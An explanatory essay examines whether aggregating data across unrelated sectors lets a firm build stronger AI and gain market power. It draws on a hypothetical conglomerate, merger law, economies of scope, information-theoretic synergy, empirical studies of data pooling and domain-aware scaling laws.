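# Cross-sector data aggregation and concentrated AI capability

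## The claim about cross-sector data and the terms it uses

Data aggregation means bringing datasets from different sources under one holder who can use them together. Companies do it by growing, by signing contracts with other data holders and by buying other companies. Competition economists are interested in it because a dataset can become more useful when its holder can cross-reference it with another. *The Economics of the Data-driven Economy and the Demand for Antitrust* lists this effect among the features of digital markets that favour a few large companies.

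Since about 2023 the argument has moved to general models, which developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The cross-sector version is that a company holding data from many unrelated lines of business can build better AI than its rivals and gain disproportionate power that way. "Better AI" means greater AI capability, which is what a firm's systems can do, as measured by tests and real tasks. "Power" mostly means market power, the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing enough customers to make it unprofitable. A firm can have one without the other. The developer of the strongest model may have little control over its prices because it faces several close rivals, while a dominant search engine may run on mediocre AI.

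The claim bundles together things that can be true or false separately. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Data from different sectors complement one another in making AI better.
2. The holder keeps the gain, because rivals can neither match the data nor do without it.
3. Joining firms from unrelated sectors extends or entrenches a strong position.
4. This happens through deals that merger control can review, under tests that recognise the harm.

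Premise 1 is stronger than the claim that more data helps. Datasets are complementary when combining them improves prediction or learning by more than the sum of what each contributes alone. If their contributions merely add up, a firm gains nothing extra from holding both. Premise 2 is needed because a gain that every rival can buy or imitate makes AI better in general without giving anyone power over others. Premise 3 is needed to get from good AI to a strong position, because a payments firm whose fraud detection improves after its owner buys some clinics may only serve its customers better, with all its old competitors still in business. "Entrench" in this premise means making an already dominant firm harder to challenge without removing a current competitor.

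Premise 4 is different because it concerns merger control, the power of public authorities to review mergers and acquisitions and to block them or attach conditions. Someone could accept that cross-sector data concentrates power but think merger control is the wrong tool because the data was combined without a merger. Someone could also reject the whole argument about data and still believe that AI capability is concentrating because chips, money or skilled people are scarce outside a few firms.

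### An invented group

A hypothetical group of companies owns a payments firm with 10 million customers, a chain of clinics with 2 million patients, and a haulage firm. Of the patients, 1.5 million are also customers of the payments firm. The haulage firm collects sensor data (speed, fuel use, engine readings) from 40,000 lorries, and these data are not linked to people. The group now wants to buy a developer of general models.

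Between the payments firm and the clinics, the group has records on 10.5 million different people. It holds both kinds of record for 1.5 million of them, which is three quarters of the patients but only 15% of the payments customers. If the law allowed, it could link those people's spending and medical histories. It can't link the lorries' sensor data to people in this way, so anything those data add to an AI model would be another kind of material, not more facts about the same people.

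The three firms all collect data as a by-product of their main business. In *Data Not Date*, the lawyers Salzberger, Iatrou and colleagues argue that merger authorities should consider data aggregation by any firm that collects and stores large volumes of data this way, not only by "big data" companies.

### How a general model is made

A general model is a large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training: they run examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international group of experts, divides this work into stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge and varied collection of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on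 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad but unpolished abilities. Fine-tuning then trains the base model for particular uses. The developer may train it on a narrower dataset, such as a large set of radiological images, or reward outputs that human judges prefer or that a program can check for correctness. Learning from use comes after release, when developers collect feedback and records of how people use the system and train on some of them in later rounds, without repeating all of pretraining. They can also connect a finished model to a database of facts, so that data improve its answers without further training.

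According to the same report, capability gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining data until January 2025. Since then, they have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from more computation when someone uses the model. A holder of specialised records has more to offer at these later stages than in pretraining, because the records are few compared with the contents of the web.

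Developers now publish some account of what they train on. The EU requires a public summary for each general-purpose model on its market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary must disclose any training on data from users of the provider's services, including its AI models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text alone. The sources include the free web archive Common Crawl, private data from partners, people's interactions with ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, text from OpenAI's earlier models, and examples of office work that experienced professionals created for training. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) also lists data from users of Google products, such as chats in the Gemini apps. According to Anthropic's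 *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company uses customers' chats and coding sessions only if people report them as feedback or otherwise allow their use.

The company most like the invented group is SpacexAI, formerly xAI. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists posts from the social network X and conversations with its chatbot Grok. For the follow-up model, Grok 4.6, the company fine-tuned on anonymised records of work in Cursor, a programming tool. So data from several services does get used to train one model, but social media, chat and programming are much closer to one another than clinics and freight. None of the four summaries names payment, medical or freight records among its sources, but they describe partners' private data so generally that it could include such records.

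The invented group's data might matter more for fine-tuning than for pretraining. If each patient's file runs to 5,000 words, the clinics' files come to 10 billion words, about a thousandth of 10 trillion tokens, and would add very little to pretraining by volume. Fine-tuning, however, uses small, specialised datasets. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* ("foundation model" is another name for a general model), the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) give health care as an example. A provider that buys access to a model can fine-tune it on treatment records it already has, while a developer that wanted to offer health care itself would first have to pay for such records. The invented group's purchase would put the model and the records under one owner.

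### Sectors are not domains

A sector is a line of business, such as payments, health care or haulage. Two sectors are unrelated if their products don't compete and neither is an input to the other. AI researchers instead divide training data by type and call each type a domain. For example, *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) sorts the pretraining sources of 52 openly available models into eight domains: books, code, encyclopedia, legal, maths, questions and answers, science, and web.

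None of the eight domains is a line of business. A clinic chain writes code, contracts and scientific text, which belong to different domains, while a bank and a haulage firm are in different sectors but both produce legal documents. Even when a domain and a sector have similar names, they are different things. Legal text is a domain that anyone can collect from published statutes and judgments, whereas legal services are a sector whose client files are confidential. The sensor data from the 40,000 lorries fit none of the eight domains.

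Researchers have repeatedly found that adding code to the training mixture improves a model's mathematical reasoning, and Hamidieh and her co-authors cite several such results. These results concern data from different domains, not different sectors. They make it more believable that different kinds of data can help each other, but they leave open whether payment records and clinic records do. Code and mathematics are also available in bulk to any developer.

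### Kinds of merger and what an authority does

Competition law classifies mergers by the relationship between the firms before the merger. A horizontal merger joins competitors, as when one payments firm buys another, and the obvious worry is the loss of a rival. A vertical merger joins a supplier and its customer, and the worry is foreclosure, in which the merged firm shuts out or weakens rivals by denying them inputs, customers or data. A conglomerate merger joins firms that are neither competitors nor supplier and customer. No rival disappears and no supply relationship comes under one owner, so anyone who expects harm has to give a longer explanation of how it would happen. Real deals often mix these types, and *Consumer Financial Data and Non Horizontal Mergers* (2025) points out that a deal with vertical or conglomerate effects may also contain horizontal elements.

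The invented group's purchase is a mixture of this sort. If the payments firm already rents the developer's model to detect fraud, the deal is partly vertical. The haulage firm and the developer look unrelated, since making a model doesn't require haulage. But the haulage firm's sensor data might be an input to a model, in which case the deal starts to resemble the purchase of a supplier, even though the haulage firm has never sold data to anyone. The classification therefore depends on whether one considers the products and services the firms sell or the data they hold.

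Public bodies such as the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority review mergers, mostly before the firms combine. Companies usually have to notify the authorities of a deal when their turnover or the deal's value passes a threshold. Officials then identify the markets affected, question customers and rivals, and ask whether there is a convincing theory of harm, meaning an account of how the merger would damage competition. They also weigh the benefits the companies promise. They then clear the deal, clear it on conditions (such as selling a business or keeping two datasets apart), or try to stop it. The Commission can prohibit a merger by its own decision, while the American agencies have to persuade a court. Prohibition is rare, and the Commission has approved over 99% of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger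 rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). In December 2026 the Commission adopted new guidelines for deals notified from 1 January 2027, which cover horizontal and non-horizontal mergers in one text instead of two. It says it will continue to block deals that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense, as The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) reports.

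### Who asserts the claim and who doubts it

Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against monopoly, gives one of the fullest recent statements of the claim. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that advantage in AI comes from combining and controlling data across markets, which she calls layered data power, and that authorities who examine one market at a time will miss it. Her layers, though, are kinds of data sorted by who controls them: a firm's own, licensed, scraped from the web, or machine-made. Her examples are firms like Google, which owns search and YouTube, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and the code-hosting site GitHub. These examples support the claim for neighbouring digital services, but much less for sectors as different as healthcare and road freight.

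In an earlier version of the argument, Vipra and Korinek held that large technology companies control most of the data people generate online, that such data gives an advantage, and that model developers therefore have a reason to join up with the companies that hold it. This concern is about vertical mergers and would hold even if combining data from different sectors brought no benefit. Other writing goes straight to remedies, such as The Conversation's *AI companies are merging or collaborating to even out the gap*, which proposes rules modelled on antitrust law to stop any one company from amassing an overwhelming lead in data.

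US enforcement agencies have moved some way in the same direction. In 2023 they issued new merger guidelines in response to a widespread view that lax enforcement had let technology platforms become extraordinarily powerful. The guidelines added theories of harm written for platforms. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, the Yale economist Snyder (2026) describes the outcome as a null result.

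Doubts about the claim concern different premises. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists the way datasets combine to create value among the things researchers still do not properly understand. It also notes that many firms can use the same data at once and that most licences for training data are non-exclusive, both of which bear on whether a data holder can keep that value. Radsch herself reports that some scholars think rivals can replace much proprietary data, and she concedes that exclusive deals between data owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare".

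Some doubts about merger control come from people who share the worry about concentration. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* reports an observation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that minority stakes, long-term contracts for computing power and partnerships may each fall short of the legal threshold for review, but may together reinforce market power. The article also gives the counterargument that merger law was never meant to catch every form of commercial influence, and that stretching it further could catch ordinary investment.

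## Economies of scope in combining and reusing data

A firm can gain from data in three ways. Its data can be pictured as a spreadsheet with a row for each case, such as a customer or a patient, and a column for each kind of information, such as age or monthly spending. The firm can add rows, and if its predictions improve, it has economies of scale. It can add columns about the same cases, and economists call the resulting improvement economies of scope in aggregation. It can also use the same data for another product, which doesn't make its predictions more accurate but saves the cost of collecting the data again, a saving called economies of scope in re-use.

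Writers on competition often mention "economies of scope in data" without saying whether they mean gains from aggregation or from re-use. Hocuk, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proposed separating the two in *Economies of scope in the aggregation of health-related data*, a working paper for the European Commission's research centre. The spreadsheet comes from a later version of that work, *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, by Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2023). The two gains have different policy implications. Economies of scope in re-use favour sharing data widely, because many people can use a dataset without spoiling it for one another. Economies of scope in aggregation favour large pools. A pool may end up with a single owner, but it needn't, as the same researchers point out, because several parties can hold rights to use it.

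### One dataset, several products

Economists worked out the theory of re-use in the early 1980s, with factories in mind. If C stands for cost, there are economies of scope in making products a and b together when

C(a,b) < C(a) + C(b).

A firm with a half-idle machine can make a second product on it more cheaply than a newcomer who has to buy a machine. Data are an extreme case, because using them for one purpose leaves them fully available for others and copying them costs almost nothing.

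Suppose the payments firm from the invented group spends €20 million a year collecting and cleaning its transaction records, €3 million turning them into a fraud detection service, and €4 million turning them into a credit scoring service, for a total of €27 million. If two firms each offered one of the services and had to collect and clean the records themselves, they would spend €23 million and €24 million, or €47 million in all. The extra €20 million is the cost of collecting and cleaning the records a second time.

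Economies of scope don't imply that one firm should own both products. The economist David Teece argued in the 1980s that if markets worked well, a firm with spare capacity could rent it to someone who already had everything else needed for the second product. By the same reasoning, the payments firm could license its records to a credit scorer. If it expands into credit scoring instead, there is probably some obstacle to licensing. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues list several for data: people don't want their personal data widely shared, firms want to keep commercial data confidential, and the original collector may lose business to whoever gets a copy. A merger is one way round such obstacles. Another is to change the rules on who may use data, the approach taken in *Using data as a production factor* (2025), a policy brief on reforming EU data law from the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

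Data that is easy to share can still be hard for a second company to collect. When someone types a search into one search engine instead of a rival's, the rival has no chance to record it.

The best-known evidence on data re-use in AI comes from China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied facial recognition firms that won contracts with public security agencies. These contracts can give firms access to surveillance video, and agencies with many cameras have far more of it to offer than those with few. They found that firms with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms with data-scarce ones. Both groups gained a government customer and its money, so the comparison partly isolates the effect of the data.

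The firms re-used the data for very different customers, police forces and private buyers of software, but the task stayed the same. A system that has learned to recognise faces for the police can recognise them at an office door, and the firms could carry over their trained algorithms as well as the video. They also got the data by contract, without a merger. For the invented group, the closest parallel is the haulage firm's sensor data. The firm might use engine readings to schedule repairs and then to price lorry insurance. It would not need payment or patient data to do so, and it would gain nothing by owning a chain of clinics.

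### When two datasets are worth more together

Premise 1 of the cross-sector claim requires that combined datasets yield more than the sum of what each yields alone. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues give two definitions of economies of scope in aggregation, and only the stricter one requires this. If f(x) is the amount of useful information that someone can extract from dataset x, the strict definition is met when f(x₁ + x₂) > f(x₁) + f(x₂). In their example, a shop that has data on both prices and quantities sold can estimate how much its sales fall when it raises a price, which neither dataset reveals alone. The looser definition requires only that the combined data predict something more accurately than the better of the two datasets does. Two datasets can meet this definition even if their information merely adds up or overlaps a good deal. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues used the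 looser definition for their measurements.

Information theory offers a way to make the strict version exact. Let Y be the thing to predict, and let A and B be two pieces of information. I(Y;A) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. Before a fair coin lands there is one bit of uncertainty about the result, and afterwards there is none, so seeing the coin is worth one bit. I(Y;A,B) is the reduction from learning A and B together. The synergy between them is

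I(Y;A,B) − I(Y;A) − I(Y;B).

If the result is positive, the two are complementary. If it is negative, they overlap. Zero means that their contributions simply add up.

Suppose A is true if the clinic prescribed a patient a medicine last month, and B is true if the patient paid at a pharmacy. The group wants to find patients who either never collected their medicine or bought some that the clinic hadn't prescribed, so Y is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Assume that A and B are independent and each true half the time. Knowing only one of them gives no information about Y, which is still as likely to be true as false, but knowing both determines Y. The synergy is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit.

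At the other extreme, B is a copy of A. Suppose the clinic and the payments firm both record dates of birth, and the group wants to know whether a customer is over 50, which is true of half of them. Either record alone answers the question, so the second adds nothing. The synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

| Case | I(Y;A) | I(Y;B) | I(Y;A,B) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is true when exactly one of A and B is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
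| B is a copy of A, and A determines Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y consists of two unconnected facts, one in A and one in B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Real cases fall in between. Most people who get a prescription collect it. If prescriptions and payments match for 90% of patients, whether or not the clinic prescribed anything, fewer patients have mismatched records, so the uncertainty about Y starts at only about 0.47 bits. Each record alone still removes none of it and the two together remove all of it, so the synergy falls from 1 bit to 0.47.

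Overlap between datasets can be hard to spot because quite different columns may reflect the same underlying fact. The Actuary's *Everyone Into the (Data) Pool* gives the example of predicting rain from water on the window and from a spouse's wet umbrella. Either observation adds little once you have the other. Spending records and medical records might overlap in the same way if both are useful for some prediction because they reflect a person's age and income.

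A synergy of zero can also mean that overlap and complementarity cancel out. This can happen when each record reveals whether a patient is over 50 but only the pair reveals whether the treatment went wrong. The measure also assumes that the analyst already knows how A, B and Y are related. In that case an extra column never hurts, because the analyst can ignore it. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result of this kind in the 1950s. But a firm has to learn the relationships from a limited number of rows, and adding irrelevant columns can reduce accuracy by giving the algorithm more chances to mistake a coincidence for a pattern.

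In the invented group, only the 1.5 million people whom the payments firm and the clinics share have a complete row. From those rows, the group could learn which spending patterns go with which illnesses, then use spending alone to guess at the health of the other 8.5 million payments customers. Any gain would come from combining a dataset that contains the outcome with one that contains information that helps predict it. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues mention a study of this type, in which De Giorgi and co-authors (2021) combined death records with credit data and predicted death rates accurately. It is one of the few examples of data from two unrelated sectors proving useful together.

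The lorry data aren't about people, so they would need a different kind of sheet, with one row per town per week and columns for total card spending, clinic visits and lorry traffic. With 300 towns, that would be 15,600 rows a year. Such a sheet might help forecast demand for freight, but it would add nothing to what the group knows about any one customer.

### Evidence on adding columns

The Dutch health study by Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues is the most direct measurement of economies of scope in aggregation. They linked monthly online survey answers from a panel of about 7,500 people to the national register of prescribed medicines, in which some 92% of the panel appeared. After cleaning, the dataset had 22,792 rows and 807 columns. The researchers used it to try to predict how people rated their own general health, and how far health or emotional problems had hindered their activities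 in the past month.

They trained prediction models on a random 5% of the columns, then on 10%, and so on up to all of them, keeping the rows the same. They repeated this with two algorithms, two time periods, several ways of removing near-duplicate columns, and different random draws. They measured accuracy by F1-score, which here runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The average score was 48. Across 864 results, a 1% increase in the number of columns went with 0.087% to 0.132% higher accuracy, depending on how they set up the regression.

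Firms add columns in steps larger than 1%. If the relationship holds over larger changes, doubling the columns multiplies accuracy by between 2^0.087 = 1.062 and 2^0.132 = 1.096, a gain of about 6% to 10%. A model with an average score of 48 would rise to between 51 and 53. The top of that range is rather generous, because the figure of 0.132 applies to only one combination of algorithm, outcome and period. The same regression gives lower figures for all the others, down to 0.049, at which doubling the columns raises accuracy by only 3.5%.

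The authors also report that returns to scope increase until a model uses about 69% of the columns (the third quartile) and diminish after that. If so, up to that point a firm with many columns would gain more from new ones than a firm with few, which the authors note could act as a barrier to entry. Later work on the theory of conglomerate mergers models how an incumbent might deter a challenger in this way. But the evidence for increasing returns is weak. In one version of the regression, the response to a 1% increase in columns is 0.096 in the lowest quarter of the range, then 0.114, 0.131 and 0.100 in the next three. The standard error on the 0.131 is 0.039, so the whole rise could easily be chance. In the most flexible version, the response is highest in the lowest part of the range.

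The word "increasing" is also problematic because these figures are percentage responses to percentage changes, and 1% of a wide sheet is many more columns than 1% of a narrow one. At a score of 48 with a quarter of the columns in use, a response of 0.112 means that one more percentage point of the columns adds about 0.2 points of accuracy. With 60% of the columns in use, a response of 0.132 means that it adds only about 0.1. Each new column therefore still adds less than the one before, which fits the paper's graphs, where accuracy rises at a decreasing rate.

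The study supports complementarity only in a limited sense. The response was 0.114 when the researchers dropped one of every pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5, and 0.069 when they dropped only near-duplicates, with correlations above 0.9. They take this as evidence that complementary columns produce larger economies of scope. The results do show that a column is worth more when the sheet doesn't already contain something similar, but low correlation is a sign of less overlap, not of positive synergy. Highly correlated columns can also be complementary. In the example where prescriptions and pharmacy payments match for 90% of patients, the two columns have a correlation of 0.8, but an analyst who removed one as a near-duplicate would lose everything the pair could reveal about patients whose treatment had gone wrong.

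Besides health, the Dutch survey covered family and household, work and schooling, and income, so the study is decent evidence that facts from several parts of a person's life help to predict health. But the researchers chose those topics as background to health, and all the data came from a research panel and a public register, not from the commercial by-products of firms in other sectors. The researchers had also hoped to add registers of mental health treatment and disability benefits, but dropped them because too few of the panel's members appeared in them. Companies trying to link customer files can expect the same problem.

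Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, offers a theoretical reason why many columns might be worth more than their sum. He assumes that all variables follow a bell-shaped distribution, that the correlation between each pair is a random draw, and that the firm has so many rows that it knows the correlations precisely. When the correlations average zero, the share of variation in the outcome that k variables explain together is, on average,

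k × Var(ρ) × E[1 / (1 − R²)],

where Var(ρ) is the variance of the correlations and R² is the share that the first k − 1 variables already explain. The product k × Var(ρ) is what the variables would explain if one simply added up their separate contributions. The last factor is always greater than 1 and grows with every variable. In Schaefer's model the whole does exceed the sum of the parts, and by more and more.

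Suppose the correlations are typically about 0.1 in either direction, for a variance of 0.01. Each variable alone then explains about 1% of the variation. Ten together explain about 11% and twenty about 27%, so the second ten add more than the first ten. This happens because a new variable is also correlated with variables the firm already has. The firm can subtract the part those variables predict, leaving a cleaner signal. In the earlier example, most pharmacy payments follow from a prescription, and the informative ones are those that don't.

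Real variables rarely have correlations that average zero. In simulations with a positive average, Schaefer found that returns first decrease, because early columns mostly repeat one another, and then increase once the shared information has been captured. If the correlations are all nearly the same size, returns only decrease. He suggests that this pattern may explain why earlier studies disagree. Lee and Wright found decreasing returns but used only nine columns, which may have been too few to reach the increase. To test his theory on real data, Schaefer trained a standard recommendation algorithm on a public dataset of film ratings and gradually increased the number of films. Returns were still increasing at 2,000 films, the limit of the data.

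Every column in that test contained film ratings from users of one website. The theory gives less reason to expect gains from combining data across unrelated sectors, because the speed of learning depends on how much the correlations vary. If engine readings from lorries had correlations of around 0.01 with everything in a medical file, the variance would be 0.0001, and ten such columns would explain about 0.1% of the variation in any outcome.

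Rows and columns may also reinforce each other. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023), an earlier study by the same economist and a co-author, used Yahoo logs of about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in the summer of 2010. It counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top unpaid result. Results for a given search phrase got better as more people searched for it, which is a gain from rows. They improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of the people searching. A detailed history lets the engine match a user with similar users who typed the same phrase before, so it learns more from each click. The study covers a single service, and its new columns were more searches by the same people, so it can't show whether purchases or medical records would work equally well.

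On this point Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, provides a useful qualification. In his model, rows and columns are complements when data are scarce and become substitutes when data are abundant. Let S be the share of variation in the outcome that the available columns could explain if the firm had unlimited rows. Better columns make an additional row more valuable only while the number of rows is below

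1 + (1/S) × (2/S − 3).

The threshold is 171 rows for S = 10% and about 19,700 for S = 1%. The invented group has 1.5 million linked rows, so its rows and columns would reinforce each other only if the columns explained at most a little over a tenth of 1% of the outcome. Better columns would still improve its predictions, but they would not make signing up more people more valuable. The formula comes from the simplest version of his model, with a single predictor, so the exact thresholds matter less than how quickly they fall as S rises.

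Some outcomes stay hard to predict however many variables a dataset includes. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) attributes this partly to error that no model could remove and partly to the difficulty of learning complicated relationships from limited data. The researchers don't expect "more data!" to be an easy answer. They also warn that digital and administrative records may be less useful for prediction than survey questions designed for the purpose. Companies hold mostly digital and administrative records. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used a long-running survey of families and children to try to predict hundreds of outcomes in young people's lives. The typical model explained 6% of the variation in composite measures, such as an index of material hardship built from 11 questions,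 and 2% in other outcomes.

### Evidence on pooling different sources

Firms in unrelated sectors often have no customers in common. Combining their data then adds rows from a different source, not columns about the same cases. This is a gain only if what an algorithm learns from one set of cases carries over to the other.

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved as products built up a longer sales history, but that adding more products made essentially no difference. In theory, both should reduce forecast errors, which shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of time periods each has been on sale. Four times as much history should therefore halve the second part of the error. According to Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues, one should expect little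 gain from adding products when their datasets barely complement each other. For example, past sales of kettles are of little use in predicting next month's sales of garden chairs.

Amazon's products share a retailer, customers, a type of sales record and a forecasting system. If pooling doesn't help there, it is hard to see why combining freight and clinic records would help a freight company or a clinic forecast its own demand. The result may not extend to other tasks, though. Schaefer notes that it assumes a fixed set of factors behind sales of all products, whereas in a recommendation system each user's choices add new facts about that user.

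Pooling data can also make models worse. *Not as simple as we thought* (Ottomano, De Felice and colleagues, 2023) tested pooling in materials science, where researchers train models to predict a material's properties from its chemical formula. Datasets in the field are small, which makes combining them attractive. For electrical resistivity, the original dataset had 400 measurements, and a larger archive offered 6,352 more. The study combined datasets for several properties and always tested the models on held-out materials from the original small dataset.

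The researchers tried three ways of pooling the data: adding the whole archive, adding ten materials for each of the five chemical elements rarest in the small dataset, and adding the 10% of the archive that looked most unlike the materials already in the dataset. Older kinds of model, such as random forests, got worse under all three, and adding more data made them worse still. Neural networks held up better, but most of the changes in their accuracy, good or bad, were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that the archive's measurements, made under many different experimental conditions, introduced noise and bias. In a separate simulation on a single dataset, starting with the most chemically novel materials improved accuracy more slowly than picking materials at random.

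The damage came from mixing measurements of the same property in the same units. A company combining clinic files with payment records faces a larger version of this problem, because the two sources define, record and check things differently. However, materials science datasets are unusually small, and the neural networks held up better, so large modern models may not suffer as much. The effect of mixing very different text when training general models is a separate question, studied in other experiments.

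The evidence for pooling is stronger when the sources differ but the task is the same. Calzolari, Cheysson and Rovatti (2023), in *Machine Data*, studied the readings that industrial equipment produces as a by-product, which is what the haulage firm collects from its lorries. For example, a factory that runs its electric motors gently rarely sees one fail, so its own data show little about what causes failures. Data from factories that run similar motors hot, fast or under heavy load provide the missing evidence. *Machine Data* tested common machine learning classifiers and found that data became more valuable when they came from different sources. It also found that the value of data rises faster and faster at low volumes, then more slowly, and finally levels off.

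The rest of their paper asks who would do the pooling. In their model an aggregator collects data from many producers, analyses the pool and shares the results. Producer i gains

αᵢη(n) − γᵢnᵢ − Qᵢ,

where η(n) is the value of the analysis based on everyone's data, αᵢ is the producer's ability to profit from it, γᵢnᵢ is the cost of handling and sharing its own data, and Qᵢ is what it pays the aggregator. The payment can be negative. Producers who benefit a great deal from the analysis pay to join, and the aggregator subsidises those who benefit little, because their data are valuable to everyone else. Large producers who can analyse their own data may stay outside altogether.

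All this happens through contracts, without acquisitions, but the contracts are fragile. Producers worry that their data will reveal trade secrets, and if they insist on anonymity, the pool loses much of its value and sometimes collapses. With anonymity, the aggregator also prefers not to mix dissimilar producers. If producers compete too fiercely, some are left out or the pool breaks down. The aggregator does best with firms that operate in at least somewhat related markets but are not close competitors.

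That last result is weaker evidence against cross-sector pooling than it seems, because the model gives the aggregator another reason to prefer related firms. By deciding how much analysis each competitor gets, the aggregator can soften competition between them and take a share of the extra profit. Its preference may therefore have as much to do with market power as with how well the data fit together. For the haulage firm, the sensible partners would be bus companies or makers of farm machinery, whose engines wear out in similar ways under different conditions, rather than a chain of clinics, which has no engines to compare.

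## What mixing data from different domains does for general AI models

A sales-forecasting model has one task, so a new dataset is useful if it improves the forecasts. A general model learns thousands of tasks from one mixture of text, and data that makes it better at one task can make it worse at another. Researchers study these effects by training many models on different mixtures, measuring their performance and fitting a formula to the results.

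### The scaling law and what it leaves out

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of its training data. The best-known version comes from a 2022 study by the AI company DeepMind and takes its name from the company's model Chinchilla:

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model. The term A·N^(−α) is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B·D^(−β) is the extra loss from training on too little data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

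Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 training runs that they reconstructed from a chart in the original study, and found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Their version is

L = 1.82 + 482·N^(−0.348) + 2,085·D^(−0.366).

A model with 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens of training data would have a loss of 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13. That is equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 12%. Doubling the data would cut the last term to 0.12 and the loss to 2.10.

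D counts tokens, and nothing in the formula depends on what they contain. The invented group's clinics hold about 10 billion words of patient files. If a developer added them to 10 trillion tokens of other text, the formula predicts that the loss would fall by about 0.00001, the same as for 10 billion words of random web pages.

That figure also extrapolates the formula far beyond the data, since none of DeepMind's runs used more than 500 billion tokens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show how risky this is in *Ambiguous Fits*. They took four published sets of training runs and looked for versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, these versions gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. The same caution applies to any exponent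 fitted to a few dozen models.

### Giving each domain its own exponent

Hamidieh and colleagues changed the formula so that the type of data matters. Their 52 models have between 70 million and 20 billion weights, and the developers of all of them had published what went into the training mixture. The researchers scored the models on eleven tests, including writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP), school maths problems (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval) and trivia. For each test, they multiplied the data term B·D^(−β) by

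∏ₖ (uₖD)^(−γₖuₖ),

where uₖ is domain k's share of the training data and γₖ is a number specific to that domain and that test. If the shares stay fixed while the dataset grows, the exponent on D becomes β plus the average of the γs, weighted by share. A positive γ means that a domain makes the loss fall faster than the token count alone would predict. A negative γ means that the loss falls more slowly, which researchers call interference.

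On HumanEval, the estimates are +1.34 for maths, +0.47 for code, +0.05 for questions and answers, −0.08 for science, −0.45 for web pages, −0.69 for encyclopedias and −0.90 for books. A mix of half maths, 40% code and 2% of each of the other five has a weighted average of +0.81. A mix of half books and 40% encyclopedia has one of −0.70. These numbers show direction and relative strength but don't translate directly into percentages of loss, because the researchers converted every score to a scale based on its rank among the 52 models.

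A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Thirty of the 52 models come from DataDecide, a project that trained models of the same sizes on variants of one text collection, some without code. The data exponent on HumanEval is 0.45 for models trained on the full collection and 0.18 for those trained without code. Doubling the dataset therefore removes 27% of the data-related loss with code but only 12% without it, so models trained without code fall further behind as the amount of data grows.

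Adding the γs also made the formula much better at predicting models left out of the fitting. On HumanEval, the share of variation it explained rose from 41% to 92%, and on MBPP from 20% to 88%.

### Bonus tokens

A positive γ means that a domain is relevant to a test, which is less than premise 1 needs. Maths text might speed up learning to code by the same amount whatever else is in the mixture, and then a developer would gain nothing special from having both. To capture the complementarity that the premise requires, Hamidieh and colleagues added a number σ for each pair of domains. Each pair changes the effective size of the dataset:

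log D_eff = log D + Σ (γₖ + γₘ) × σₖₘ × sₖₘ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of domains k and m, and sₖₘ is approximately the logarithm of the number of tokens from the scarcer one. If σ and the two γs are positive, the model performs as if it had trained on more tokens than it really had. The researchers call the difference bonus tokens. There are none if either domain is missing.

If a mixture contains 100 billion tokens of code and 1 billion of maths, s is about 20.7, the natural logarithm of 1 billion. Doubling the maths raises s to 21.4, but doubling the code does not change it. If something similar held between sectors, whoever owned the scarcer records would control the size of the bonus, as people worried about cross-sector data would expect.

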